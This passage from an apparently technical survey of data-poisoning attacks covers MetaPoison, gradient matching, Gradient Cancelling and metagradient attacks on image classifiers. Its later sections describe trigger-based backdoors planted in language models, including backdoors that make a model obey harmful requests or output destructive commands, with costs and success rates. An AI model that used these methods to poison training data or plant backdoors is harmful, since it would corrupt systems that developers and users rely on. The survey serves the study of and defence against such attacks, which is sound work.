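The attack might also have failed against the convolutional network because the simulated run was too short. The 2017 paper doesn't give the number of simulated steps for that network, so it is hard to judge how much this mattered. Short runs were enough for the attack to work on the other models.

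Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) removed several of these limitations in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*. Their attack on networks with two hidden layers simulated 700 or 800 training steps, the same number the victims later trained for. They optimised 350 poison points together and poisoned up to 35% of the training set. They suggest that an attacker may have more flexibility to move the decision boundary of a deep network than of a simpler model, which is nearly the opposite of the 2017 suggestion. However, their networks were smaller than the 2017 convolutional network, with about 25,000 parameters for digits and clothing and 199,000 for colour photographs.

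Huang, Geiping and colleagues gave a different explanation in *MetaPoison*, a 2020 paper on targeted attacks. They state that the 2017 attack does not work for deep networks, but they attribute this to the method. In their experiments, poison optimised against a single surrogate network overfitted to that network's weights at that stage of training, and failed against a newly initialised network. They also argue that differentiating through many steps adds numerical error, so a longer simulation could make the gradient less accurate.

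Overfitting would help explain why logistic regression was so much easier to attack, since its training moves toward the same solution on every run. This explanation applies to the 2017 experiment only if the victim's training differed from the simulated run, for example in its random starting weights.

Huang and colleagues tested their diagnosis by simulating only two training steps at a time, starting from many partly trained networks. With 1% of the training data poisoned, networks trained from scratch gave a chosen CIFAR-10 image the attacker's label in 40–90% of cases, depending on the network and the pair of classes. This is strong evidence that a small share of poison can control how a deep network classifies a particular image, but weaker evidence about indiscriminate attacks, because overall accuracy hardly changed. When Lu and colleagues adapted the method to lower overall accuracy,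 a ResNet-18 lost about 2 percentage points, compared with 5.5 under TGDA.

Attacks can also succeed by differentiating through the whole training run instead of a short simulation. Engstrom and colleagues did this in 2025 and lowered a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%. Even a network that resisted indiscriminate attacks could still be vulnerable to other kinds of poisoning. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) reports that backdoor attacks generally succeed more often against models that learn their own features than against linear ones.

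## Which shortcuts avoid differentiating through the whole run?

An attacker who differentiates through the whole training run has to repeat the run every time the poison changes. To find a useful change to the poison with less computation, the attacker can simulate only the next few steps of training, or compare gradients at a single set of parameters without simulating any training. They can also pick a bad model in advance and look for data that would make it a stationary point.

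### Looking two steps ahead

MetaPoison, the attack by Huang and colleagues, is targeted and clean-label. The attacker chooses one test image, such as a photograph of a bird, and a false label, such as "dog". Here L is the loss on that image under the false label, so the attacker minimises it. The poison points are correctly labelled training photographs of dogs. The attacker may shift each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels and remap the colours slightly.

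Starting from a partly trained network, the attacker simulates two training steps on a mixture of clean and poisoned data, then differentiates L through them with respect to the pixels of the poison points. This is ordinary unrolling with a very short run. To make the result useful to an attacker who does not know the victim's random start, Huang and colleagues average it over many networks:

1. Train 24 networks from different random starts, each for a different number of epochs. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)
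2. Copy each network, simulate two steps on the copy, and compute L.
3. Average the 24 losses, differentiate the average with respect to the pixels, and update the poison.
4. Train each original network for one more epoch without poison, and restart any that has reached the last epoch from new random parameters.

The attacker repeats the last three steps 60 times. Because the networks are at different stages of training, the poison has to steer them toward the attacker's goal throughout training.

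The earlier one-parameter example, in which the attacker wants to raise L, shows why the stages matter. With x_c = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, looking two steps ahead from w = 0 gives a gradient of −0.05, which has the wrong sign for a victim who keeps training. Looking two steps ahead from the clean solution, w = 1, gives +0.065. Their average is slightly positive, so including the later model is barely enough to correct the sign.

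In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues altered 500 dog images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, to attack one bird image at a time. For each of ten birds, they trained six new networks from scratch. A ResNet-20 classified the target bird as a dog in 72% of cases. When the victim started from a pretrained network that the attacker also had, about 25 altered images out of 50,000 were enough for a 100% success rate. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack also succeeded in more than 15% of cases on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its architecture and training procedure.

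An attacker who looks ahead only two steps learns little about how effects build up over a victim's run, which lasted about 80,000 steps in these experiments. Huang and colleagues defend the short look-ahead by citing Shaban and colleagues' error bound for truncated gradients. That bound assumes strong convexity, and even then, two steps reduce the bound by only 2% when the condition number is 100. The attack's success against newly trained networks is better evidence that the shortcut works.

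The attack also takes a lot of computation. Making 500 poison points took about six GPU-hours on a small network, and *Witches' Brew* equates the total to nearly 8,900 epochs of ordinary training.

### Correcting for the learner's response

TGDA (total gradient descent ascent) treats poisoning as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The attacker leads by choosing the poison, and the learner follows by training on it.

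Lu and colleagues alternate between changing the poison to raise L and updating w to lower 𝓛. For the attacker's step they use the total gradient, which includes the learner's expected response. The ordinary gradient wouldn't work because L is measured on validation data and depends on the poison only through w, so the gradient is zero when w is held fixed. Here the total gradient reduces to the implicit formula, which they compute with conjugate gradients. They save computation by training the learner for only 20 steps after each change to the poison, instead of retraining it to convergence.

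The implicit formula assumes that the learner has reached a minimum. It usually hasn't, so the attack works better if the learner is updated as the poison changes. In the one-parameter example, a learner left at its clean value of w = 1 gives a slope of zero, which doesn't show the attacker how to change the poison. Once training on the poison has moved the learner to w = 2, the formula gives the correct gradient of 0.5. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a three-layer network on MNIST. When the learner never updated, the poison lowered the victim's accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points. The drop was 1.0 points with one learner step per attacker step, and 1.5 with 20. Using 20 attacker steps per learner step increased the drop to 1.7 points but took ten times as much computation.

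A second network produces all the poison, so the running time does not grow with the number of poison points. Lu and colleagues first train this network to reproduce its inputs. Without this pretraining, the attack lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by 0.4 points instead of 1.1, and the altered images looked clearly unlike digits.

TGDA is an indiscriminate attack. On CIFAR-10, with 3 poison points for every 100 clean ones, it lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network from 69.4% to 65.2% and took 42 hours. When Lu and colleagues adapted MetaPoison to the same goal, it took 35 hours and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. For a ResNet-18, they had to split the dataset into eight parts and attack each on its own GPU, which took 162 hours. They considered the attack still too computationally demanding for ImageNet.

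### Matching gradients

If an attacker could slip the target image into the training set under its false label, the victim would learn the error directly. At each step, that image would contribute the gradient of L. *Witches' Brew* describes a way to get nearly the same contribution from correctly labelled images. Write g_A for the gradient of L with respect to the parameters, and g_P for the sum of the training gradients of the poison points. The attacker minimises

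1 − (g_A · g_P) / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_P‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The objective is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular, and 2 when they are opposed. Their lengths do not affect it, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) match perfectly. The attack ignores length because gradients vary so much in size during training that no fixed set of images could match their size throughout.

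The attacker needs only one network, already trained on clean data, and never updates it. They take training images from the class of the false label and add random noise within the permitted limit. Then they adjust the pixels for 250 steps to reduce the objective. They repeat this from eight random starts and keep the best result. Each step requires the derivative of the poison points' gradients with respect to their pixels, the same mixed second derivative as in the implicit formula. The steps require no inverse Hessian, simulated training or clean data.

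Aligned gradients help the attacker because a step that lowers 𝓛 then also lowers L, provided that the step is small enough. Let g be the gradient of the whole training objective, φ the angle between g and g_A, and c the largest curvature of L. A plain gradient step with learning rate η lowers L whenever

η · c < 2 cos φ · ‖g_A‖ / ‖g‖

(*Witches' Brew* prints the ratio of lengths the other way up, which cannot be right. For L = ½w² at w = 0.1 and a training gradient of 1, the printed version would permit a learning rate of 1. That step takes w to −0.9 and raises L from 0.005 to 0.405.)

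If the gradients stay aligned for the rest of training, the victim approaches a stationary point of L without training on the target. This assumption is demanding because the attacker aligns the gradients at one set of parameters, while the victim passes through thousands of others, and because g includes the clean images, which are at least 99% of the data in most of these experiments. The paper checks the assumption by measuring the alignment during training. In a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data, the alignment stayed positive throughout. In one trained on clean data, it was positive at first but then turned negative, so ordinary training was pushing the target away from the false label.

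With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and changes of up to 16 brightness levels, the attack succeeded against 90% of newly trained ResNet-18s, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. The attacker has to allow for random crops and flips, which victims commonly apply to their training images. When the victim used them, the success rate was 32.5% if the attacker had not, and 91% if the attacker had also applied them and differentiated through them.

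The attack transferred unevenly between architectures. On a benchmark with 100 targets and a tighter limit of 8 levels, poison made on a ResNet-18 worked in 45% of cases against the same architecture, 36% against MobileNet-V2 and 8% against VGG11. Making the poison on six networks, two of each type, raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%.

The largest experiment was on ImageNet. Altering 0.05% of the training set, or about 600 photographs, by at most 8 levels caused 80% of ResNet-18s trained from scratch to misclassify the target. Making the poison took less than four GPU-hours. By the paper's estimate, MetaPoison would have taken more than 500 GPU-days.

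### Why one image is easier than all of them

Neither MetaPoison nor the attack in *Witches' Brew* is meant to lower overall accuracy, since a visible drop would expose the attacker. MetaPoison had a negligible effect on overall accuracy until poison made up 10% of the training data.

In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) used gradient matching to try to lower overall accuracy. They replaced g_A with the gradient of a reversed loss, which is low when the model misclassifies clean data. With 3% poison, a ResNet-18 lost 6.0 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. This drop is slightly larger than under TGDA, but small for a method that could control the predicted label of a chosen image nine times out of ten with 1% poison.

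The likely reason is that few training images affect how the network classifies one unusual bird, so a small amount of influence from the poisoned data can determine the result. An attacker who wants errors on ordinary test images has to counteract the influence of every clean training image of the same kind at every training step.

### Choosing the bad model first

Mei and Zhu's attack already aimed for chosen parameters, but it still had to calculate how training would respond to each change in the data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, removed that calculation. They fix the bad parameters w* first and look for poison points that satisfy the stationarity condition there:

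Σ ∂ℓ/∂w (clean points) + Σ ∂ℓ/∂w (poison points) = 0 at w = w*

Here ℓ is the loss on a single point. This is called the KKT attack. Because w* is fixed, the first sum is constant, and the attacker only has to choose poison points whose gradients cancel it. The equation contains no inverse Hessian because it does not depend on how the trained parameters change with the data.

In the one-parameter example, suppose the attacker wants the parameter to be 2. At that value, the clean data contribute 2 − 1 = 1 to the gradient, and a poison point at x_c contributes 2 − x_c. The attacker solves one equation to find that the two cancel at x_c = 3. If no feature may exceed 2.5, a single point can contribute only −0.5, so the attacker needs two points at 2.5.

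The attacker still needs a suitable w*. It should make many errors on test data but fit the clean training data fairly well, because otherwise a small amount of poison could not keep the model at w*. Koh and colleagues use a heuristic to find candidates. They train a clean model, flip the labels of the test points it fits worst, add copies of these points to the clean training data, and train again. The clean model already partly fits the flipped labels, so learning them does not greatly worsen its fit to the clean data. Varying the number of copies and the cutoff for how poorly a point must fit gives a set of candidates, and the attacker tries them all.

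For two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, Koh and colleagues also proved that the poison needs only two distinct points. If some set of poison points produces w*, copies of one point from each class can also produce it, with no more points in total. The proof assumes that the set of permitted points is convex, and the numbers of copies may be fractional. For a support vector machine, the gradient of the hinge loss at a penalised point is −y·x, so the search for the two points is a convex problem once the attacker has fixed the numbers of copies. A solver can therefore find the global optimum. Koh and colleagues designed the attack to get past filters, and the strongest of their attacks raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24% with 3% poison.

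### Adding points until the model arrives

The KKT attack requires the attacker to decide in advance how many poison points to use, and it doesn't guarantee that the trained model will be near w*. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, solve both problems for convex models by adding one point at a time:

1. Train a model w on the clean data and the poison so far.
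2. Find the possible point on which w has the largest loss compared with w*.
3. Add that point to the poison and repeat.

The attack adds each new point where the current model's loss exceeds the target's by the most. Suya and colleagues use this largest gap, taken over all possible points, as the distance between the two models. They prove that, with a suitable regulariser, this distance is at most of the order of (log T)/T after T points. The bound is lower when the target w* fits the clean data well, which supports Koh and colleagues' way of choosing w*.

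The paper also gives a minimum number of poison points. Leaving out regularisation, and writing w for any rival model, it is

n_p ≥ (clean loss of w* − clean loss of w) / max (ℓ at w − ℓ at w*)

where the maximum is over all possible poison points. For training to end at w*, the poison has to make up for the target's worse fit to the clean data. If w* has a total clean loss 500 higher than that of w, and no single point favours w* by more than 2, the attacker needs at least 250 points.

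Suya and colleagues compared their attack with the KKT attack, using the same targets and the same number of poison points. Besides the digits 7 and 1, they used census data on 15,682 people, where the attacker wanted the model to misclassify one group of low earners as high earners. The last two columns give accuracy after the attack, on that group only for the census data and on all test images for the digits:

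| Victim and goal | Poison points | Minimum number | KKT attack | Suya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, census group, 0% accuracy | 1,866 | 1,667 | 15.4% | 0.5% |
| Support vector machine, digits, 10% error | 5,458 | 3,850 | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Support vector machine, digits, 15% error | 6,192 | 4,904 | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| Logistic regression, digits, 15% error | 3,907 | not computed | 97.1% | 87.1% |

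The KKT attack did slightly better in one case but had almost no effect on logistic regression, where its search is no longer convex. In the census example, the new attack used only 12% more points than the minimum.

The indiscriminate attacks needed a lot of poison. On the digits, which had 13,007 clean training images, an error of about 10% required a training set that was 30% poison. But the minimum number of poison points applies to one particular bad model. Another model with the same error might need fewer points, and neither paper offers a way to find the one that needs the fewest.

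The method has a guarantee, but it is slower because it retrains the model for every poison point. It is also less general, since it assumes the attacker can choose any features and labels, and its theory does not cover deep networks.

### Cancelling the gradient of a deep network

Lu, Kamath and Yu's 2023 paper extends the KKT attack to deep networks under the name Gradient Cancelling. For each of the clean and poisoned data, let g be the average gradient at w*, and let ε be the number of poison points per clean point. The attacker minimises

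½ ‖g_clean + ε · g_poison‖²

Write r for the sum inside the bars, which is the part of the gradient that the poison has not yet cancelled. With n clean points, the derivative with respect to a poison point x_c is

(1/n) · (∂²ℓ/∂w∂x_c)ᵀ · r

This has the same form as the implicit formula, with r in place of the product of the inverse Hessian and ∂L/∂ŵ. Automatic differentiation computes it in about the time an ordinary gradient takes. The attacker never retrains the network while adjusting the poison.

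To choose w*, Lu and colleagues take a trained network and directly change its parameters, within a size limit, so that it makes more errors. An attacker who can only submit data to the victim can still do this to their own copy of the network. Lu and colleagues prepare several bad models with different limits, discard those that poisoning seems unable to reach, and keep the one that performs worst on validation data.

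The table compares Gradient Cancelling with earlier attacks at ε = 0.03 by the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after retraining from scratch. TinyImageNet is a collection of 100,000 small training photographs.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | TGDA | Gradient matching | Gradient Cancelling | Bad model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 2.8 | 3.3 | 23.0 | 70.9 |
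| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.0% | 1.5 | 2.8 | 6.1 | 20.0 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 1.1 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 24.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 5.5 | 6.0 | 13.7 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 4.4 | 5.5 | 13.2 | 24.8 |

Gradient Cancelling did more than twice as much damage as either of the other two attacks in every row, so earlier indiscriminate attacks were weak largely because they were poorly optimised.

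The MNIST figures overstate the attack's effect, because the poison points had pixel values outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues clipped them to that range, the drop in accuracy shrank from 9.6 to 5.9 points for the convolutional network and from 23 to 11 for logistic regression. These are still the largest drops for that amount of poison, but only the clipped points are images that someone could submit. Lu and colleagues do not report clipped results for the two ResNets.

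### How much poison does a given model need?

With a given share of poison, some bad models are unreachable however well the attacker optimises. In logistic regression with labels of −1 and +1, the dot product of w with the gradient of one point's loss is −t/(1 + eᵗ), where t = y·wᵀx is positive when the model classifies the point correctly. This dot product is never below about −0.28. For w* to be stationary, the total gradient there must be zero, so its dot product with w* must also be zero. If the clean data contribute an average of +0.1, the poison has to contribute −0.1 per clean point, which no choice of images can achieve with fewer than 0.1/0.28 ≈ 0.36 poison points per clean point. Linear regression has no such limit if the features are unbounded, because one sufficiently extreme point can contribute a gradient of any size.

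Lu and colleagues tested the threshold on small two-class problems, and the attack reached its target once the share of poisoned data exceeded the threshold. For networks, exceeding the threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient. They also applied the two-class formula to datasets with many classes because it predicted their results better than the proven bound did, so the thresholds for those datasets are rules of thumb.

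For the bad models in the table, the thresholds ranged from 0.98 to 2.48 poison points per clean point, far above 0.03, but the attack still did considerable damage. A trained model can fall well short of w* and still be much worse than the clean one, so aiming for w* may be useful even when the attack can't reach it.

Attackers can also lower the threshold by aiming for a less confident model. Halving every weight of a linear classifier makes its probabilities less extreme without changing its predictions. When Lu and colleagues halved the target parameters for logistic regression, the threshold fell from 1.15 to 0.54, and the damage at ε = 0.03 rose from 23 to 44 points. For the convolutional network, the damage rose from 9.6 to 12.0 points.

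### Why a zero gradient does not guarantee the bad model

If the training objective is strictly convex, a zero gradient at w* guarantees that training ends there. A network's objective is not strictly convex, so there is no such guarantee. Suppose the objective, with the poison included, is (w² − 1)², whose gradient is zero at −1, 0 and 1. If the attacker chose w* = 0, the gradients cancel exactly, but 0 is a local maximum, and a victim who starts near it will move away. If the attacker chose −1, w* is a minimum, but a victim who starts at 0.1 and takes small steps will still end at 1.

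Gradient Cancelling does not check for either problem. Lu and colleagues mention that one could add requirements on curvature or stability, but their attack only shrinks the gradient, and not to zero. They accept a bad model if the objective falls below a tenth of its initial value. Because the objective is the squared length of the gradient, the remaining gradient can be almost a third as long as at the start.

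Only retraining can show where the victim ends up. When the share of poison equalled the threshold, the convolutional network lost 23.8 points, compared with 24.8 for the bad model itself, and the ResNet-18 lost 20.0, compared with 21.7. Training therefore produced models about as bad as the bad models themselves, though not necessarily identical to them. Lu and colleagues retrained with the same random seed for every attack, which makes the comparison between attacks fair but doesn't show how much the damage varies with the seed. Their attacker also knew the victim's architecture and clean training data. In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues used Gradient Cancelling as the baseline for an attack that differentiates through the whole run.

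## What changed when the whole run could be differentiated at scale?

Engstrom and colleagues had to overcome two obstacles before they could poison a network by differentiating through its whole training run. The first was memory, which REPLAY dealt with by recomputing past training states instead of storing them all. The second was that many of the exact metagradients of ordinary training were infinite, and the finite ones were generally no help in optimising the data. They traced this to the training procedure, under which the final loss can change so erratically with the data that its slope at one point is a poor guide to its value a short distance away.

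### Exact gradients that mislead

Suppose that changing a poison point by an amount z changes the attacker's loss by

z + 0.1 · sin(100z)

Overall, the loss rises with z, increasing by about 0.95 from z = 0 to z = 1. But its slope is 1 + 10 · cos(100z), which cycles between −9 and 11 about every 0.06 units of z. An attacker at z = 0.03 would correctly calculate a slope of about −8.9 and move the wrong way.

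A standard condition in optimisation theory, β-smoothness, rules this out. A function is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. A step of 1/β times the gradient g then raises the loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2β). In the example β is 1,000, so the steps with this guarantee are tiny, and an attacker who takes them stops at the top of the nearest ripple.

A single operation inside the optimiser can make metagradients infinite. Adam divides each parameter's update by √v, where v is a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. The slope of √v is 1/(2√v), which is 500,000 at v = 10⁻¹² and infinite at zero. When Engstrom and colleagues fine-tuned language models with Adam, they added a constant inside the square root to keep the slope finite. With a constant of 10⁻⁷, the slope never exceeds about 1,600.

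### Measuring smoothness with three training runs

Engstrom and colleagues call a training procedure metasmooth if its result changes steadily as the data, or anything else fixed before training, change. To measure this, they train three times with the same random choices: once on the original images, once on images shifted by a small distance h in a random direction, and once on images shifted by 2h in that direction. If the three models have losses L₀, L₁ and L₂, the measure is

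|(L₂ − L₁) − (L₁ − L₀)| / h²

A small value means the second shift changed the loss about as much as the first. The measurement doesn't use a metagradient, so numerical errors in the backward pass cannot distort it. But it depends on the choice of loss, and a value such as 200 is hard to interpret.

For practical comparisons they therefore use a score based on the trained parameters. Each parameter counts as +1 if both shifts moved it in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The score is the average of these, weighted by how far the parameter moved between the first run and the third. Here is an example with three parameters:

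| Parameter | First run | Second run | Third run | Same direction? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.30 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.10 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 | No | 0.10 |

The score is (0.30 + 0.10 − 0.10)/0.50 = 0.6. The highest possible score is 1. If the three runs ended at unrelated parameter values, the score would be close to 0.

This checks only one random direction from one starting dataset, so it could easily miss rough spots elsewhere. But the score was still informative when Engstrom and colleagues tested many ways of training a ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with noise added to 1,000 training images. They scored each procedure, then used metagradients to alter those images and raise the validation loss. The loss rose more for procedures with higher scores.

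### Making training smoother

The standard procedures scored badly. The researchers tried a fixed menu of changes and kept the combination with the best score:

- **Wider layers.** The network for the poisoning attack was twice the usual width.
- **Earlier normalisation.** Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network to a common mean and spread. It made training smoother when it came before each layer's nonlinear function instead of after it.
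- **Average pooling.** Max pooling shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each patch, so a tiny change can switch which value gets through. An average changes gradually.
- **A smaller output.** They scaled down the last layer's output by a factor of about ten. A likely benefit is that the model becomes less certain. With two classes, outputs of 5 and 0 give a probability of 99%, while 0.5 and 0 give 62%.

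Batch size also mattered. The smoothest procedures were nearly as accurate as the best ones, so an attacker loses little by simulating one. The victim may not train that way, and Engstrom and colleagues tested that case separately.

### The attack on CIFAR-10

They divided the 60,000 photographs in CIFAR-10 into 40,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The attacker could alter 1,000 of the training images, or 2.5%, and wanted to lower accuracy on the test set as a whole. The poison points started as ordinary images with their correct labels. The attacker then repeated three steps:

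1. Train a network from a new random start, with the data in a new random order and the current poison included.
2. Differentiate the loss on a batch of validation images through the entire run, with respect to every pixel and label of the 1,000 poison points.
3. Move each of these values by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, then bring the pixels back into the range from 0 to 1 and the labels back to valid probabilities.

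The labels were soft, so an image could end up labeled, for instance, 60% cat and 40% truck. Starting a new training run at every step keeps the poison from overfitting to one network's random initialization. Huang and colleagues had blamed this kind of overfitting for the failure of the 2017 attack.

The poison lowered test accuracy from 92% to 78%, almost tripling the error rate. A single-layer network trained on clean images does better, at 83%. With the same share of poison and the same pixel limits, Gradient Cancelling, which is designed to produce a bad model chosen in advance, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

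Lu, Kamath and Yu had reported a much larger drop for Gradient Cancelling, 13.7 points on a ResNet-18 with 3% poison. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to the pixel limits, because the earlier poison contained values that no real image can have. That may not fully explain it, because Lu and colleagues' poison for a convolutional network on MNIST kept more than half its effect after they clipped it. The two experiments also used different networks, and Lu and colleagues added their poison to the clean data instead of replacing clean images with it. The metagradient attack's tenfold advantage therefore holds for one setup and might be smaller in others.

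### Does the victim have to train smoothly?

An attacker cannot make the victim use average pooling or a scaled-down output. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained a standard, non-smooth version of the network on the same poisoned data. Accuracy fell 10.2 points, from 92.8% to 82.6%, which is about 70% of the drop for the smooth version. An attacker can therefore compute poison on a smooth surrogate and use it against a victim who trains normally.

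However, this transfer was easy because both networks were variants of the same small classifier and trained on the clean images the attacker had used. The attacker knew the other 39,000 training images, had 10,000 validation images from the same source, and could replace existing images in the dataset. A contributor to a public image collection could gather similar photographs but would rarely know exactly what else the victim would train on. The attacker could also use soft labels, which many attackers could not, since image collections usually record a single class for each picture.

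The calculation also takes a lot of computation. Differentiating through a backward pass takes two to three times as many operations as the backward pass itself, on top of the runs that REPLAY repeats. It also requires 32-bit arithmetic and can't use the specialised software that speeds up normal training. The attacker has to update the poison sequentially, because each update depends on the previous one. This is manageable for CIFAR-10, where 12 passes through 40,000 images in batches of 250 come to 1,920 training steps. For a large language model, each update would take several times the computation of pretraining.

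Engstrom and colleagues computed metagradients for a language model with 2 billion parameters, but they used them to select useful fine-tuning data, not to poison it. They also differentiated through only the last 150 steps of the run, because they considered the effect of giving an example extra weight only at the step where that stretch began. The selected data improved the model's score on a reasoning benchmark by 1.5 points. An attacker could reverse the sign of the metagradient to look for harmful examples, but the paper's poisoning results all come from one small image dataset.

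### Metagradients and text

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so an attacker can't follow a metagradient from one sentence to a slightly different one. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, instead differentiate with respect to the weight of each training text. The resulting number estimates how much the trained model would move towards a chosen goal if that text counted slightly more. They use it as a reward to train a second language model, which writes the texts. Without metagradients, they would have to train a model on each generated dataset and give every text in it the same reward, which they estimate could take thousands of times more computation.

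In one experiment, a generator model paraphrased Wikipedia articles, and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on the paraphrases for 96 steps. The goal was to draw a QR code in GPT-2's weights, with each square black or white depending on whether one weight rose or fell. After 200 rounds of improving the generator, the 21-by-21 code was scannable. In a smaller version, which drew the number 67, the paraphrases still looked normal.

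The smaller version also suggests that an attacker may need to differentiate the whole run. Only metagradients through all 96 steps produced a perfect picture, and that took a second attempt. Metagradients through one or eight steps did less well. The attacker also had to simulate Adam, the optimiser that the target model used. The method failed with a single step of plain gradient descent, where the metagradient reduces to the dot product of two gradients, much like the quantity in gradient matching.

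Thrush and colleagues warn that adversaries could use the technique for subtle poisoning. In their experiments, the researchers controlled a model precisely, but the target trained only on generated text, whereas a poisoning attacker would control only a small fraction of the training data. For a larger target model, a version of Llama 3.2, the researchers had the resources to differentiate through only one training step.

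### Approximate gradients on larger datasets

*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) avoids the backward pass through training. It uses influence functions with an approximate inverse Hessian to choose 100 training examples and edit them. On CIFAR-10, the goal was to make the model assign a chosen label to a chosen test image. The edits raised the probability of that label in all 2,000 trials. It was the model's top prediction in 37% of trials after the edits, up from 10% before. The 10% starting rate is expected because every class served as a target, including the correct one. In the 1,800 trials where the model did not already predict the target label, the attack made it do so in 547, or 30%.

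These models were retrained on the edited data for only one epoch, starting from a nearly finished checkpoint. The effect faded with longer retraining, as one would expect from a derivative taken near the end of training. The method did much worse on text. Rosser and colleagues edited 100 children's stories to make a language model with 8 million parameters prefer one animal's name over another. The probabilities shifted in the intended direction, but the top prediction changed at only about 0.1% of positions. The edits were also easy to notice. In their printed example, a story about a spinning birdcage becomes ungrammatical text full of bees. They conclude that there is no good evidence such attacks would survive full pretraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a later study of edited training data, gives a similar assessment of the method.

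Influence estimates are often too crude for defenders as well. *Delta-Influence* reports that two leading methods, one of them the approximation used in *Infusion*, often fail to trace a model's abnormal behaviour to the poisoned examples that caused it. The paper proposes a new method for tracing them.

*Winter Soldier* (2025) extends gradient matching to language models. The attacker chooses a secret prompt and a secret response for the model to learn. The attack leaves this pair out of the training data and optimises other text so that its training gradient points in a similar direction to the pair's gradient. Because text isn't differentiable, the attack optimises the probability of each possible token at each position, then samples text from those probabilities.

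### Why hand-written poison can be enough

The most successful poisoning of large language models uses none of this mathematics. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) made each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

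Researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

An attacker with this goal doesn't need a metagradient because they already know what to write. Each poisoned document demonstrates the behaviour they want, and ordinary training teaches the model to imitate it. The clean data barely interfere, since they rarely or never contain the trigger. This probably explains why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data.

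General damage is harder to show with an example. Label flipping, the obvious manual method, hardly affected the convolutional network that Lu and colleagues tested. An attacker who wants to cause general damage gains much more from calculating which changes would do the most harm.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, where they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests followed by a trigger. In another experiment, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, but further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

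People can also influence models through ordinary writing, without a trigger. *Small edits, large models* (2026) reports that 125 Wikipedia edits by a small group of volunteers measurably changed how language models behaved on the edited topics. The paper also describes MAGIC, a method by Ilyas and Engstrom that backpropagates through the full training process to estimate the effect of removing a document. The same kind of derivative can therefore help investigators find which documents influenced a model.

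### Choosing among hand-written examples

Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) show in *Pick Your Poison* that even when poison is written by hand, the choice of which prompts carry it can still be optimised. They fixed the trigger, the target behaviour and the number of poisoned examples, and varied only that choice. Across three backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

Their method uses no gradients of the victim. They fine-tune the model on several hundred random poison sets, measure how well each works, and train a small text model to predict the result from a set's contents. This scorer then ranks hundreds of thousands of new sets. They test the ten most promising ones by actually fine-tuning on them, add the results to the scorer's training data, and repeat. Gradients appear only in the rival methods, which rank individual examples by their estimated influence.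 The table gives success rates when each method could use 1,500 fine-tuning runs:

| Method | Refuse harmless requests | Output a destructive command | Agree to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the random sets | 39% | 76% | 52% |
| Strongest influence-based ranking | 58% | 68% | 41% |
| Learned scorer | 72% | 92% | 67% |

Better estimates of each example's influence would not close this gap, because the effects of poisoned examples do not simply add up. For the refusal backdoor, Muhamed and colleagues built a set by adding the most useful example each time. Two examples had no effect, three gave a success rate of 33%, and four gave 76%. Four copies of the best single example had no effect. Engstrom and colleagues' image attack largely avoids this problem, because it recalculates the metagradient with all 1,000 poison points in place after every small change. In *Pick Your Poison*,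 an example is either in the set or not, so there are no small changes to follow.

Muhamed and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary because an attacker could optimise the content of candidate examples and then search for the best combination. The search is already affordable. A small fine-tuning run takes about three minutes on one GPU, so 1,500 runs take about 75 hours and cost roughly $75 to $150 by the paper's estimate. The search also works without access to the model's weights. Through a commercial fine-tuning service, two poisoned examples among 200 clean ones gave a 72% success rate on Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, compared with 46% for the best of 200 random pairs.

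These clean datasets were very small, and the results were sensitive to their size. When the researchers doubled the clean data but kept the same poison, the success rate fell to zero if every training step used the whole dataset. With the small random batches that practitioners normally use, it still reached 71% in some runs.

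## How can a trained generator replace a separate optimisation for each poison point?

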